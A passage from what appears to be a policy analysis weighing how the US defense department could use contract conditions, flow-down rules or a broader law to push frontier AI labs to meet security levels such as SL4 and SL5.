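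Moderate conditions are more realistic. A lab might accept rules that cost $50 million a year to meet, especially if it had already planned some of the work. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* argues that companies that invested early in meeting defense security requirements gained a competitive edge, and predicts something similar for AI. A lab already close to SL4 might welcome a condition that its rivals could not meet. But if only one lab could meet it, the department would depend on a single supplier, which it said in June it wanted to avoid.

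The department would have more influence if the condition covered all defense-related sales. A lab might give up a $150 million contract but hesitate to lose every defense contractor as a customer. Read literally, section 1513 applies to companies with their own agreements with the department, so a lab that sold to the military only through Palantir might escape it. The department could close this gap by requiring its contractors to impose the same rules on their suppliers.

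A law that set security requirements for every frontier lab, whether or not it sold to the military, would take away the option to refuse them. Ladish doubts that SL5 is achievable without some mandatory effort of this kind. Such a law would also stop labs from gaining an advantage over US rivals by spending less on security. However, it would not bind foreign competitors, and labs still could not install chips that have not been built yet.
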